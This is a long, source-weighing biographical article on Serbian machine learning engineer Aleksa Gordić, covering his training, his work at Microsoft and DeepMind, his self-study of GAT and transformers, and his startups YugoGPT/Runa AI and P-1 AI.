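# The career of Aleksa Gordić, machine learning engineer and startup founder

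## Who is Aleksa Gordić, and how did he get from electronics to Microsoft?

Aleksa Gordić is a Serbian engineer who works in machine learning, the building of software that learns its behaviour from data where a programmer would otherwise write out the rules. He trained in electronics in Belgrade, worked at Microsoft on the HoloLens 2 headset, moved to London to join DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and left to found companies of his own. He also runs The AI Epiphany, a YouTube channel and online community on AI papers and code. His posts so far:

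- 2013–2017: bachelor's degree, School of Electrical Engineering, University of Belgrade
- 2017: software engineering intern, Telocate, Freiburg, Germany
- 2018: software research engineer, Federal University of Ouro Preto, Brazil
- 2018–2020: software engineer, Microsoft, Belgrade
- 2020–2021: Software Engineer II, Microsoft, Belgrade
- 2021–2023: research engineer, DeepMind, London
- From 2023: founder of the startups Ortus AI and Runa AI
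- By 2026: technical lead at the AI lab of Ashish Vaswani, after co-founding another startup, P-1 AI

Vaswani is the first-named author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

Most of the years come from Weekday's *Aleksa Gordić*, a page on a recruitment site that appears to copy his LinkedIn entries. AI Speakers Agency's *Aleksa Gordic*, a biography from a bureau that books him for talks, agrees on 2018, 2020 and 2021. Both may well draw on the same online CV, so their agreement is weak evidence. The last entry comes from gordicaleksa, his own profile on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nearly all the information about what happened between the dates comes from Gordić himself, in interviews from about 2020 onwards.

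His early work was mostly in computer vision, which extracts information from images and video, such as where a hand is or which way an eye is pointing. He later became a research engineer at DeepMind. Research engineers build and run an AI lab's experiments and systems, often without holding a doctorate. Jony Hudson, who had the same title at DeepMind, said in *Ask me anything* (Hiscott, 2021) that mathematics and programming underpinned all the research he worked on. Gordić studied plenty of mathematics but came to programming late.

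### Electronics in Belgrade

Gordić wrote his first program at 19. In Analytics India Magazine's *Interview With Aleksa Gordić, Machine Learning Engineer At Microsoft*, from about the end of 2020, he said that nobody around him worked in technology when he was growing up. His first lessons were in Pascal, a teaching language from around 1970, and he wrote the code on paper. He said it felt like growing up in the 1980s.

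In Joberty's *A talk with Aleksa Gordić, creator of YugoGPT* (2024), Gordić said he graduated in 2017 from ETF, the Serbian initials of the University of Belgrade's School of Electrical Engineering, which matches Weekday's dates of 2013 to 2017. The podcast SuperDataScience's *What will humans do when machines are vastly more intelligent?* (2024) gives his subject as electronics and computer science. Electronics made up the larger share. In a podcast interview, What's AI's *Leaving Deepmind to start his own Startup! Aleksa Gordić* (2023), he described designing radio circuits down to the shapes on the chip, including drawing by hand the layers of metal and polysilicon for an up-converter, a circuit that shifts a signal to a higher frequency.

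He also learned to program microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and instruments, in the language C, and he wrote VHDL, a language for describing circuits, for chips that an engineer can rewire after manufacture. He studied C++, Java, a lot of mathematics and digital image processing as well. He told Analytics India Magazine that he learned these subjects through two "threads", his formal education and the study he had done in his free time since he was at least 14, but he did not say which subject belonged to which. The omission matters a little because image processing is the only subject on the list that relates directly to his later job.

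Gordić turned to software towards the end of his degree. He told Sharma in *Forging Your AI Career with Aleksa Gordić* that he had concentrated on hardware and then saw how much more there was to do in software. So he taught himself to write Android apps and started going to hackathons, where small teams build a working program in a day or two, and datathons, where teams analyse a dataset.

In 2016 or 2017 (he was not sure which when SuperDataScience asked), Gordić and at least one partner put a small meme app on Google's app store and waited for it to spread, but it hardly did. He said they had not understood the market or how crowded it was, and he concluded that he should get some credentials and knowledge before trying again. In 2024, with his startup already running, he told Joberty that he had been planning one since he graduated in 2017, and that Microsoft and DeepMind were steps towards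 it. Hindsight may have shaped that account, but the failed app is at least consistent with it.

### Two stays abroad and an abandoned master's

His first job in software was an Android internship in Germany in 2017. Weekday and AI Speakers Agency identify the employer as Telocate, and Weekday places it in Freiburg. According to AI Speakers Agency, he worked on an Android app that produced ultrasonic chirps, short sounds too high to hear that sweep from one frequency to another, and he wrote the parts that synchronized devices over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Chirps are useful for measuring distance because software can time their arrival more precisely than that of a steady tone. His training had already made him familiar with signals, which eased his move into software.

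He mostly remembers the people around him in Germany, who made him competitive. He told Sharma that he had thought of himself as a "renaissance man" but realised there that he would have to put his energy into one field.

In 2018 Gordić stayed in Brazil, at the Federal University of Ouro Preto, where, according to AI Speakers Agency, he solved several optimisation problems with heuristic algorithms. An optimisation problem involves finding the best of many possible arrangements, such as the shortest route through fifty towns, and there are often too many for any computer to check. A heuristic is a rule that finds a good answer quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. The agency does not report which problems he worked on or whether the results were published. Gordić rarely mentions the research. When he talked about Brazil on SuperDataScience, he described sharing a house with eleven Brazilians,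 half of whom spoke no English, so he had to get by in Portuguese.

Meanwhile, he had enrolled in a master's degree at the University of Belgrade and dropped out, as he told What's AI. Weekday lists the master's as running from 2017 to 2020, and AI Speakers Agency mentions his studies without saying that he left. Gordić's own account should carry more weight, since people rarely claim to have dropped out of a degree they finished. His enrolment may have lapsed in 2020, or someone may have just entered that year in a form. By then he had been at Microsoft for about two years.

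Gordić skipped the master's partly because he could not bear sitting in a classroom for generic courses he had no say in. He had also already decided to move from electronics to software engineering, which required algorithms, data structures and software design, and the broad master's programme would have taught him these slowly. He thought it unlikely that the teachers at one's own faculty would be the best in the world at the particular thing one wanted to learn. A doctoral student with the right adviser might be that lucky, he thought, and he could imagine having done a PhD, but he would still skip the master's.

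This is weaker as general advice than it sounds, and he partly concedes that by resting the case on his own self-discipline. He had shown some evidence of it after getting bad marks in German at the start of high school, when he taught himself the language, reading eleven German books in about a year and a half. He also already had an engineering degree, and he told Analytics India Magazine that his grounding in electronics, computer science, mathematics and algorithms let him catch up. He had no degree in machine learning, but the summary that What's AI printed above the interview is wrong to describe him as reaching Microsoft and DeepMind "without an official degree".

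### Getting into Microsoft

While he was in Germany, Gordić wrote to a friend who had done several internships at Facebook, Google and similar companies to ask how to get in. The friend told him to work through *Cracking the Coding Interview*, a book of practice problems.

The advice makes sense given how these interviews work. The candidate solves a short programming problem in front of an interviewer, usually in less than an hour, and a correct answer is not enough if the method is slow. For example, the task might be to find two numbers in a list of *n* that add up to a given total. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a list of a million numbers. A better one uses a hash table, a data structure that can look up an item quickly, in roughly the same time however many it holds. The program goes through the list once, checking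 for each number whether the one that would complete the total has already appeared, and finishes in about a million steps. Someone who has practised a few hundred such problems will see this method at once, while someone who has spent his time drawing chip layouts may not.

Back in Belgrade he studied algorithms as hard as he could, using the book and competitive programming websites, where people race to solve algorithm problems, and entering more hackathons and datathons. He told Sharma that Facebook and Microsoft both rejected him before Microsoft hired him. He told What's AI that almost every company rejected him the first time he applied. He thinks this is common but engineers seldom talk about it, so outsiders assume that good engineers get in on their first attempt.

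A summer camp in machine learning helped Gordić get a job at Microsoft. Someone told him about it roughly three days before the deadline, and he applied at once. The organisers worked at Microsoft, where he also had a separate application under way, and he credits the camp and the application together for the job. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, but practice problems alone had not got him in before, and at the camp people from the company could watch him work.

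Around the end of 2020, Gordić told Analytics India Magazine that he had started machine learning two and a half years earlier, at Microsoft's camp, so the camp was probably in the middle of 2018. According to Weekday, he started working at Microsoft that same year. His time in Brazil, the camp and the new job therefore all fall within 2018, and according to AI Speakers Agency, Brazil came before the job. Neither biography gives months, so I would not date these events more precisely than the year.

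Gordić has given different accounts of how he became interested in machine learning. He told Sharma that working on HoloLens awakened his interest. He told What's AI that he had gone to the camp because he was already interested in artificial intelligence, and that he saw software engineering as a temporary stage. The 2020 interview, which is closest to the events, also dates the start of his interest to the camp. He was probably curious about the field before Microsoft hired him and had a practical reason to study it afterwards.

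### HoloLens 2

Microsoft opened a development centre in Serbia in 2005 with eight engineers, and twenty years later it employed more than 800 people, according to Microsoft's *Two Decades of Innovation* (2025). Gordić joined the HoloLens team as a software engineer and has called it the best thing that could have happened to him. His colleague Nikola Milosavljević, who joined Microsoft in 2012, also worked on the project in Belgrade, on face tracking and how the headset processes its surroundings, according to his Microsoft staff page.

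HoloLens 2 is a pair of smart glasses for mixed reality. Through clear lenses, the wearer sees the real room and computer images that seem to stand in it, which Microsoft calls holograms. Microsoft announced the device on 24 February 2019 in Barcelona, so Gordić must have arrived before the public knew about it. It weighs 566 grams, with the battery at the back of the head for balance. TalTech's *HoloLens 2*, an equipment page from a university in Estonia, lists four ordinary cameras that track head movement and two infrared cameras that track the eyes. The headset also tracks the hands and finger positions, and the wearer can grab a hologram and move or resize it.

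All of this depends on computer vision. Microsoft's *The making of the HoloLens 2* describes how Jamie Shotton and his colleagues trained AI models to follow hand motion and eye gaze and put them on the headset itself. Gordić told What's AI that he worked on the eye tracking. The infrared cameras film the eyes, and software uses the images to estimate the "gaze vector", a line from the eye out into the room in the direction the wearer is looking. If the line meets a hologram, the headset can detect that the wearer is looking at it and respond.

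Eye tracking is the only part of the device that he claimed as his own there, and AI Speakers Agency says only that he was a computer vision engineer on HoloLens 2. He told Analytics India Magazine that by late 2020 he was collecting and preparing data, training vision models and measuring how much computation each one needed, which matters when a model runs on a battery-powered device that someone wears. He had also built from scratch the software that scored the models, and he oversaw the labelling, in which people mark the right answers on training images. He was describing his whole job, on a team that worked on devices "like" HoloLens, so some of these tasks may not have involved the eye tracker.

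In his first year he wrote mainly C++, which suits code that runs close to the hardware. After he switched to machine learning, he worked mostly in Python with PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit. He said Microsoft had hired him as an ordinary software engineer, then moved him to machine learning projects after colleagues noticed how much of the subject he was learning in his own time. Weekday labels both of his Microsoft jobs "Machine Learning", but he seems to have added that label later to the job that began in 2018.

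Microsoft promoted him to Software Engineer II, the next grade up, in 2020, according to both Weekday and AI Speakers Agency. The agency describes the new post as work on computer vision, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and "human understanding", presumably software that reads a person's hands, eyes and face. That year he also spent about three months rebuilding the system from a single deep learning paper, reporting to the wider team as he went. He presented papers at internal reading groups with Microsoft's teams in Cambridge and Zurich, and noted that most of the Cambridge people had already worked in research at Microsoft.

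## How did he reach DeepMind without a machine learning degree?

DeepMind hired Gordić as a research engineer in 2021, after about three years at Microsoft. He had learned much of his machine learning in his free time, publishing code on GitHub and videos on YouTube as he went. For one of those projects, he rebuilt a model by Petar Veličković, a DeepMind researcher, who then referred him for a job there.

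### Two weeks in, two weeks out

He began with Andrew Ng's popular online teaching and some research papers, but soon preferred to plan his own studies. In late 2020 he told Analytics India Magazine that people still working through books and courses were "at an intermediate level at best".

Gordić described his study method to SuperDataScience in 2024. He picked one subfield and gave it about three months, divided into two-week blocks. In the first block he only took things in, starting with easy blog posts and videos to pick up the vocabulary, then moving on to papers, books and other people's code. In the next block he had to produce something, such as a program, a blog post or a video, and then went back to reading. He borrowed the idea from powerlifters' training cycles and said there was nothing special about three months.

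He used the method mostly in 2020, when he wanted a rough overview of the whole field. He admitted that nobody becomes a leading expert by changing subjects every three months.

Gordić started with computer vision because of his job. In 2020 he moved on to language and the transformer, and then to machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items. He wrote in a TOPBOTS article that he spent a little over two months on graphs instead of the three he had planned. At some point he also studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He told Analytics India Magazine that what he learned in 2020 came to about three quarters of a PhD "in units of effort", though this can't be verified. He also said that burnout had become a real problem.

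The TOPBOTS article shows how he read research. He advised getting an overview first and then reading the papers roughly in the order they came out, since the later ones build on the earlier ones. His list therefore opens with DeepWalk, an older method that borrows from language processing. DeepWalk moves at random from one item in a network to the next and treats the resulting chain as a sentence. Items that often appear close together get similar descriptions, as words do in some language software. Gordić was glad he had studied language processing first. Next came a family of methods with heavy mathematics, and he told readers not to worry if they didn't follow it the first time. After that came the simpler and more popular family that includes Veličković's model.

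### Rebuilding the graph attention network

Veličković and five co-authors published the graph attention network, or GAT, in 2018. It works on graphs, which are made up of linked items called nodes. The standard practice example is Cora, a set of 2,708 research papers linked by citations. The task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. A paper's words help identify its subject, and so do its citations, because papers mostly cite others on the same subject.

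GAT uses both. Each paper starts with a list of numbers, *h*, that describes its words, and the model updates the lists in four steps:

1. It multiplies every list by the same table of learned numbers, *W*.
2. For paper *i* and each paper *j* linked to it, it computes a score from their two results, again using learned numbers.
3. It converts the scores into weights, *α*, that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
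4. It adds up the results for the linked papers, each multiplied by its weight. The new list is *h*′ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*Wh*ⱼ), where σ is a simple function that keeps the whole calculation from being just one long multiplication.

A paper also counts as linked to itself, so its own words stay in the sum. The earlier graph convolutional network adds up neighbours in much the same way but with fixed weights. GAT learns its weights, so in principle it can give an irrelevant citation very little influence.

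Gordić's *pytorch GAT* (2020) is his PyTorch version of the model. He reported that it classified 82–83% of the test papers in Cora correctly and scored 0.973 out of 1 on a harder protein dataset, the same as the published results. Training on Cora took about ten seconds on his graphics card, so a beginner with a modest computer can try it.

He put much of the work into making the model easier to learn. He wrote a notebook that mixes explanation with code the reader can run, and he programmed the central part in three ways. He advises beginners to start with the second version, compare it with the first, and end with the third, which is the fastest and the hardest to follow. Another script visualizes the data and the model's learned weights.

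From those pictures, he found that on Cora, GAT had learned to give all of a paper's neighbours practically the same weight, so it was behaving much like the older model with fixed weights. He checked this by calculating the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. For four neighbours, the entropy is 2 bits if the weights are equal and 0 if one neighbour has all the weight. Across Cora, the entropies matched those of perfectly even weights. On the protein data, the weights were much more uneven, at least in the first layer.

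In the second and third layers for the protein data, nearly all the weights came out as 0. That can't be right, since the weights around each node should add up to 1, yet the model reached the published score. Gordić wrote that he did not know why and put the problem on his list of things to fix. It is a real gap in the project, although few people would have noticed if he had not mentioned it.

Veličković and his colleagues "highly" recommend Gordić's version to beginners in the notes to their official code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. According to gordicaleksa, the project had about 2,700 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) on 27 June 2026. The recommendation is better evidence of quality than the star count, though Veličković also became a friendly contact of Gordić's.

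On the same date three of his other teaching projects had fewer:

- **Transformer** (about 1,100 stars): a version of the original 2017 model, with tools for visualising the harder ideas.
- **JAX** (784): tutorials on JAX, a Google toolkit for machine learning. He had still been planning to try JAX at the end of 2020.
- **Neural style transfer** (452): a program that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. It can also reconstruct only the content or only the style.

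### Why he started The AI Epiphany

Gordić wanted to learn by teaching and to become known. He told Sharma that he got the idea from Gary Vaynerchuk, an American entrepreneur who urges people to document their work in public as they go. He had the time because of the pandemic. He was shy on camera at first but kept going. He chose very technical material because he preferred a small audience that knew the subject to a large one of beginners.

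In some of the videos, which ran for an hour and a half or two hours, Gordić went through a paper formula by formula or stepped through a running program line by line. *Developing a Deep Learning Project* used his transformer code as a case study and covered the data, the training and how he managed his time. Videos like this were the last step of his study method, and they also let strangers watch at length how he worked.

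Gordić told What's AI that many DeepMind employees had commented on his videos well before he joined the company, some saying that he had explained a paper better than they could. He also told SuperDataScience that classes at MIT and Stanford had watched his videos. He had heard this from people there and did not name the courses, so the claim is hard to assess. The channel brought in some money from sponsors, but its main value to him at this stage was that people in the field already knew his name when he wanted a job.

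### The referral and the interviews

In the podcast interview *Google Maps Travel Time Prediction Algorithm & AI Research at Google Deepmind*, Veličković said he grew up in Belgrade and joined DeepMind as a research scientist after submitting his PhD at Cambridge in 2019. By Gordić's account, Veličković noticed him when he was making videos about papers such as GAT, and the two started chatting. It helped that they were both from Serbia. By the time the question of a job came up, Veličković knew him personally, had seen his code, and was comfortable recommending him.

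Veličković then wrote to a recruiter on a Friday, and the recruiter replied half an hour later that he had been following Gordić's work for months. Gordić had a call the following Monday to begin the interviews, for which he had not started preparing. He told What's AI that "very intense" was an understatement for the weeks that followed, but he did not go into what he studied.

He has said little about the questions either, except to tell SuperDataScience that he had to pass hard technical interviews at both Microsoft and DeepMind. The best guide to the DeepMind interviews is Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2021), in which an anonymous person who accepted an offer describes a talk about background and interests, then a two-hour quiz on computer science, mathematics, machine learning and statistics. After that came one interview on machine learning, one on coding, and a conversation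 with a team lead. This person had applied online and waited four months. Gordić reached the interview stage much faster. He probably faced similar tests, but an anonymous post isn't enough to confirm that.

If the quiz was anything like this, the mathematics he learned in Belgrade and his practice for the Microsoft interviews must have helped. He understated his education when he told What's AI that he had come to the field with "zero background in all of these things".

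He also didn't need an exception to be considered. Gu, in *[Jobs] DeepMind Applied (MTV, LON) is hiring Research Engineers*, an undated advertisement from a manager at DeepMind, asked for a master's or a PhD, or a bachelor's degree and several years of engineering work in industry. She also wanted strong programming skills and knowledge of machine learning, and preferred people who had worked with product teams. Gordić had a bachelor's degree and years of engineering at Microsoft, some of them spent training vision models for a product. He said that lacking a higher degree was no obstacle to becoming a research engineer. He believed that DeepMind required a PhD for research scientists, but stressed that this was only his understanding.

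Self-study explains part of his hiring. It gave him much of the knowledge, and Veličković might never have heard of him without the GAT videos and code. But his degree and job made him a plausible candidate on paper, and the referral spared him the wait that other applicants faced. When What's AI asked whether GitHub or YouTube had helped him more, Gordić said it was hard to estimate and immediately described the referral. Someone who copied his study plan without his engineering background, or without an insider to refer them, could easily get a different result.

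### Images and text at DeepMind

He probably started at DeepMind in autumn 2021, since he said he had been there almost a year and a half when he left in spring 2023. He joined an applied team, whose work was closer to Google's products than to research papers, but his first task was to help the Flamingo researchers.

Flamingo is a model that takes in text mixed with images or video and answers in text. If you show it a few pictures with the answers you want, then a new picture, it tries to continue in the same way. *Flamingo* (2022) describes how the researchers joined a model that processes images to Chinchilla, DeepMind's large language model (a model trained on text to predict what comes next). They left Chinchilla's learned numbers unchanged and trained new layers that feed it information from the pictures. With as few as four examples per task, Flamingo beat all earlier methods of this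 kind on 16 tests. On six of them, with 32 examples, it also beat the best models trained specially for the task.

Gordić said he helped integrate some datasets and maybe helped review the paper. Data mattered a great deal in this project: the overall score of a smaller Flamingo fell by more than 17% when the researchers left out the web pages that mix pictures and text. But Gordić did not say which datasets he handled or whether they were for training or testing the model, so there is no way to tell how much his work mattered. He said he could not be a co-author because the project was already winding down when he arrived.

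The paper is consistent with this account but offers only limited support for it. Its acknowledgements list Gordić among 29 colleagues thanked for "useful discussions, suggestions, feedback, and advice", but do not mention any work on datasets. This is the only public credit found for his DeepMind work.

For his last six or seven months he worked on getting models of this type into various Google products. He handled inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. The largest Flamingo has 80 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each they take up 160 gigabytes, too much for any single chip of the time, so engineers have to split the model across many. Gordić ran these models on clusters of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's internal tools hid a lot of the complexity, and he said he did not always have a sense of what was happening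 underneath. When he asked some of the core Flamingo people how the splitting worked, they told him somebody else had written that part.

He did not name the products, and no public Google or DeepMind page is known to credit him for this work. Companies seldom publicly name the engineers who put a model into a product, so the lack of credit is no reason to doubt him, but he is the only source for what he did in those months.

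## Why did he leave DeepMind, and what did he found?

Gordić left DeepMind in March 2023 to start a company. He told What's AI that he left on more or less the day OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, which was 14 March. In an interview that SuperDataScience aired on 16 April 2024, he said the anniversary of his departure had been about 20 days earlier, which also points to March. A few weeks after he left, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, and Google DeepMind (2023) announced the new name on 20 April. His profile lists "Google DeepMind", but he worked only at its predecessor.

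He said he had joined without planning to stay long, because he did not want a manager telling him which task to do next. He also thought people glorified jobs at big technology companies, where somebody has to fix bugs and maintain existing products.

A failed transfer seems to have determined when Gordić left. He wanted to move to a team that built larger models, but he found the process "very painful" and concluded that he would not stay long enough to make the move worthwhile. Someone who is still trying to change teams has not quite decided to leave, so I think the transfer mattered more than he suggests.

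In 2024 he told SuperDataScience that he was 29 and saw no reason to wait. At worst, he said, he would join an AI lab and try again a few years later. He considered his biggest career mistake to be never looking at his colleagues as possible co-founders during about five years at Microsoft and DeepMind, even though he had always meant to found a company. Within roughly a year of leaving DeepMind, he had lost two co-founders.

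### Ortus

His first product was Ortus, an extension for the Chrome browser. It let people type questions about a YouTube video and get answers with timestamps showing where the speakers had covered the point. It also summarised the whole video and each chapter. Ken Jee, who interviewed Gordić for KNN's *Why He Left Google DeepMind at the Peak of AI Hype*, had it working on his own channel.

Developers usually build such a tool from the transcript. A program splits it into passages, records when each one begins, and uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The program converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to a large language model along with the question. The model writes the answer, and the passages' start times become the links into the video.

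Gordić kept his code private but said it included his own logic for routing questions. He also said he had to plan for times when OpenAI's service was overloaded, so Ortus evidently relied on OpenAI's models.

He said people on Twitter would put together a basic version in 30 or 40 minutes and tell him it was the same thing. Most of his work went into what those demos left out. The panel that viewers saw on YouTube had to send data to a second script running in the background of the browser, which passed it on. Google had changed its rules for extensions, and he reckoned 95% of the documentation online was obsolete. The worst part was the Google log-in button, because every code sample he found was broken and he had to combine five or six sources to get one that worked. He also built the data pipelines, the server and a payment system.

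He was probably right that the demos hid a lot of work, but little of it required a DeepMind engineer. He acknowledged to What's AI that web developers now had a good chance of competing with machine learning experts on products. His example was Pieter Levels, a founder working almost alone who, by Gordić's account, was taking in about $100,000 a month from an app that generated pictures with someone else's model. Gordić thought his expertise would be more useful at a company that trained models.

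Gordić co-founded Ortus with a friend, who later left, partly for financial reasons. A product designer helped with the design. By mid-2023, Gordić had turned down offers from venture capitalists because he wanted to be surer of the idea first.

The extension was meant as a small test of his plan for a rival to YouTube built around AI, and it failed. He told SuperDataScience that people applauded it on social media, but his usage figures showed that the same people were not using it. His large following had brought people to the product once, but they did not come back. He said he could have realised before launching that most viewers are passive and don't want to type questions.

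### Open-NLLB

The company name stayed in use after the extension ended. In October 2023, Analytics Vidhya (2023) introduced Gordić as the founder of Ortus AI but described his work there as replicating Meta's translation project, No Language Left Behind (NLLB).

Meta released the project's model, NLLB-200, in 2022. It translates between any two of 202 languages, for a total of 40,602 translation directions. Many of these languages have very few translated texts to learn from. According to The Next Web, Meta's researchers interviewed speakers about their needs, developed a method of mining data for training sentences, and trained the model on both those sentences and human translations. Meta AI reported an average improvement of 44% over the best earlier systems.

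Meta called the release open source and published the code for training the model and re-creating the dataset. But the licence for the model's weights, or parameters, ruled out commercial use. Gordić wanted to produce equivalent weights that businesses could use too. With Meta's code, he could in principle gather the data again, repeat the training and choose his own licence for the weights.

The restriction bothered others too. *No Language Left Unlocked dataset*, a post on a forum for translation software, describes an attempt to get around it by translating millions of sentences with Meta's model and training new models on the results. This avoids repeating Meta's training, but the new models may learn the mistakes of Meta's model.

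Gordić told SuperDataScience that while working on Open-NLLB he moved from translation to building a language model for Serbian. He did not mention a finished translation model. His tests that summer may have helped change his mind. He compared NLLB, GPT-4, Google Translate and several other systems on English-to-Serbian translation, and Google Translate came first. By December he expected LLMs to replace the older kind of translation system altogether.

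### YugoGPT

YugoGPT is a language model for Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, whose speakers can understand one another. Gordić told Joberty that he had the idea on 25 October 2023. On 15 November, the American company Together AI gave him access to 16 A100s, Nvidia chips for training AI models. He later also had 16 of the newer H100s, and said that using 32 such chips for three months would have cost him $100,000.

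The model has 7.24 billion parameters, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Gordić, 2024, *YugoGPT*). Gordić started with Mistral 7B, an open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) from the French company Mistral, and continued its training on tens of billions of tokens, or pieces of words, in the new languages. A model that already contains a good deal of knowledge about the world needs much less text to learn another language than a new model would. Training crashed at least twice, once because a chip failed and once because of how he was saving his progress.

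Much of the text came through Nikola Ljubešić, a Croatian language researcher, and CLASSLA, a centre for South Slavic language data. Ljubešić (2023) confirmed this in a Christmas message to a mailing list and called YugoGPT "the most productive project I have ever seen". He had helped with the project, but his message is at least independent evidence that the model existed within two months of the idea.

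No standard test existed for a Serbian language model, so Gordić had to make one. He explains how in *First Serbian LLM Eval*, which he wrote for Weights & Biases, a sponsor of the work. He chose nine English tests of common sense, general knowledge and reading, totaling 67.9 million characters. Google Translate would have charged about $1,360 to translate them, but volunteers from his online community split the text among their free monthly allowances. A bug in his code then ruined about 30 million characters of translated answers, which would have cost another $600, and the volunteers translated them again.

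Google Translate was often too literal. It translated the name of the band Green Day into Serbian as "zeleni dan". Gordić therefore had GPT-4 correct Google's translations. He tried making it explain its reasoning first, but the results were consistently worse and cost more. A human annotator who worked with Ljubešić agreed that GPT-4 had improved the text significantly, and in a few cases she preferred its version to her own.

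She also found a weakness in Winogrande, one of the nine tests, that matters for the scores. The model has to choose which of two options fits a gap, as in "Ana lent Marko her umbrella because _ was getting wet". The program puts each name in the gap and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the words that follow. The name with the higher total is the model's answer. In English the model has to understand the situation, but in Serbian the verb takes a different ending for a man and a woman, so grammar alone can give the answer away.

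Gordić thought that small gender and grammar errors would not matter over a very large number of questions, though he said this was untested. Random mistakes may well cancel out, but a clue in the grammar would favour whichever model is best at Serbian. A high score on that test is therefore better evidence of good Serbian than of common sense.

He compared YugoGPT with Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 2 7B and GPT2-orao, an earlier Serbian model, and called it the best open-source base model of its size for these languages. That was plausible at the time, but *SambaLingo* (2024) soon introduced a Serbian model of about the same size. It averaged 0.54 on the paper's own set of tests, against 0.44 for Llama 2 7B. The paper's Serbian results do not include YugoGPT, so they don't show which model was better. In English, YugoGPT scored 58.11% on a set of hard school science questions, according to Hugging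 Face's leaderboard in March 2024.

Gordić recalled open-sourcing the model in December 2023, but the edit history of its Hugging Face page begins on 22 February 2024. In his December report he still listed publishing the base model as a next step, after a web app where people could try it. He was probably thinking of the announcement, which he said brought coverage on hundreds of websites and invitations from television shows. He turned the invitations down.

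The version he published is licensed for commercial use, but it only continues text rather than following instructions, and it has no safeguards against offensive output. Others have still built on it. According to its Hugging Face page, Tito-7B-slerp blends the weights of YugoGPT with those of another model, layer by layer, and was scored on Gordić's Serbian tests. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) cites both YugoGPT and the test set.

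### Runa AI

Gordić set up Runa AI to make money from this work. MLOps Community's *Pioneering AI Models for Regional Languages* (January 2024) still listed him as the founder of Ortus AI, around the time he was telling Joberty about Runa AI. It is unclear whether he renamed the first company or registered a second.

Runa AI planned to sell models that each handled English and one other language. Gordić admitted that ChatGPT worked fairly well in Serbian, but companies using it had to send their data to OpenAI, and some could not or would not do that. YugoGPT's parameters take up about 14.5 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a company could run the model on its own computer. Runa AI also offered stronger versions that customers could use over the internet, and a chat service called yugochat. Gordić wanted to add a platform where companies without AI specialists could build assistants to search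 their own documents.

He told Joberty that most of the big banks and the Serbian state had been in touch, though he named no paying customer. He planned to cover the region's other languages, then look at Southeast Asia, and eventually support every language. But he told SuperDataScience that a business could not focus on very small languages because it would have nothing to sell. His market was therefore languages that were big enough to have customers but that GPT-4 did not yet serve well, and it was likely to shrink as the large models improved.

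In early 2024 he had a presentation ready for investors and expected to raise a first round soon. By April he had parted with a co-founder who had found him on LinkedIn. The two had spent time building together before committing, but they turned out to be a bad match. He was running the company alone and advertising for a technical co-founder in his LinkedIn job title.

Another model followed that August. Featherless AI's *SlovenianGPT* (2024) describes it as a 7-billion-parameter model that Gordić made from Mistral 7B in the same way. No public source reports that Runa AI completed its funding round or gives the date when Gordić stopped working on the company. In April 2026, a Serbian government office and 11 institutions and media organisations signed an agreement to develop a national language model for Serbian, according to UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National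 Large Language Model* (2026).

### P-1 AI

Gordić's next company, P-1 AI, had far more money and more experienced partners. On 28 April 2025 it announced a $23 million seed round, a startup's first large investment, led by Radical Ventures. The investors included Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and Peter Welinder of OpenAI. *What if AI could design a jet engine—or even a starship?* (Goldman, 2025) names three founders: Gordić; Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus; and Adam Nagel, who had worked at Airbus's innovation centre. In Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, a 2025 podcast interview, Eremenko also calls Susmit Jha a co-founder and says the company was about nine months old, so it probably started in the second half of 2024.

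P-1 AI was developing Archie, an AI agent meant to join an engineering team as its most junior member. Archie would interpret requirements, sketch early designs and check them against regulations, using the design and simulation software engineers already had.

The main obstacle was a lack of training data. Eremenko gave the example of asking a model what would happen if the wing area of an Airbus A320 grew by 10%. To answer reliably, he said, the model should ideally be trained on millions of aircraft designs, but there may have been only a thousand since aviation began, and companies keep most of them private. P-1 AI therefore set out to generate imaginary designs. Its software combines virtual parts such as motors, pipes and shafts, and physics simulations calculate how each combination would perform.

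Nobody can simulate every possible design, so the company samples many that are close to designs engineers use and a few from the extremes. Bad designs are still useful because the model can learn why they are bad.

Each example pairs a design, *d*, with its performance, *p*. Archie can then learn to predict *p* from *d*, and to propose a *d* that achieves a required *p*. The second task is harder because several designs may meet the same requirement, or none may. Archie also has to find errors and fill in missing parts. Eremenko said that any engineering task is some sequence of these operations. One language model talks to the user, breaks the task into steps and passes them to more specialised programs. These include a neural network that works on graphs and quickly estimates the results of a full simulation, and a language model that can no longer use English but can reason about designs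 written as code.

Gordić's job was to train and adapt the models. He compared the approach to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned first from human games and went on to beat human champions at the board game Go. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, whereas a simulated cooling system is only as accurate as the physics in the simulation, and Archie could learn the simulation's errors.

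P-1 AI started with home air conditioning, where the physics is fairly easy to simplify. Data-centre cooling systems, which have about a thousand different parts, came next. Eremenko hoped to multiply the complexity by ten each year, which would bring the company to aircraft, with about a million parts, in three years. He called the final goal "engineering AGI", after artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He conceded that there was not yet a good way to measure Archie beyond letting people try it and form an impression. The company was working on a test for both Archie and human engineers.

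On 27 June 2026, Gordić's profile, gordicaleksa, listed P-1 AI as a startup he had "previously co-founded", so he left in the 14 months after the funding announcement. No public source gives the date or the reason. The profile's status line still read "building an engineering AGI for the built world", presumably because he had forgotten to change it.

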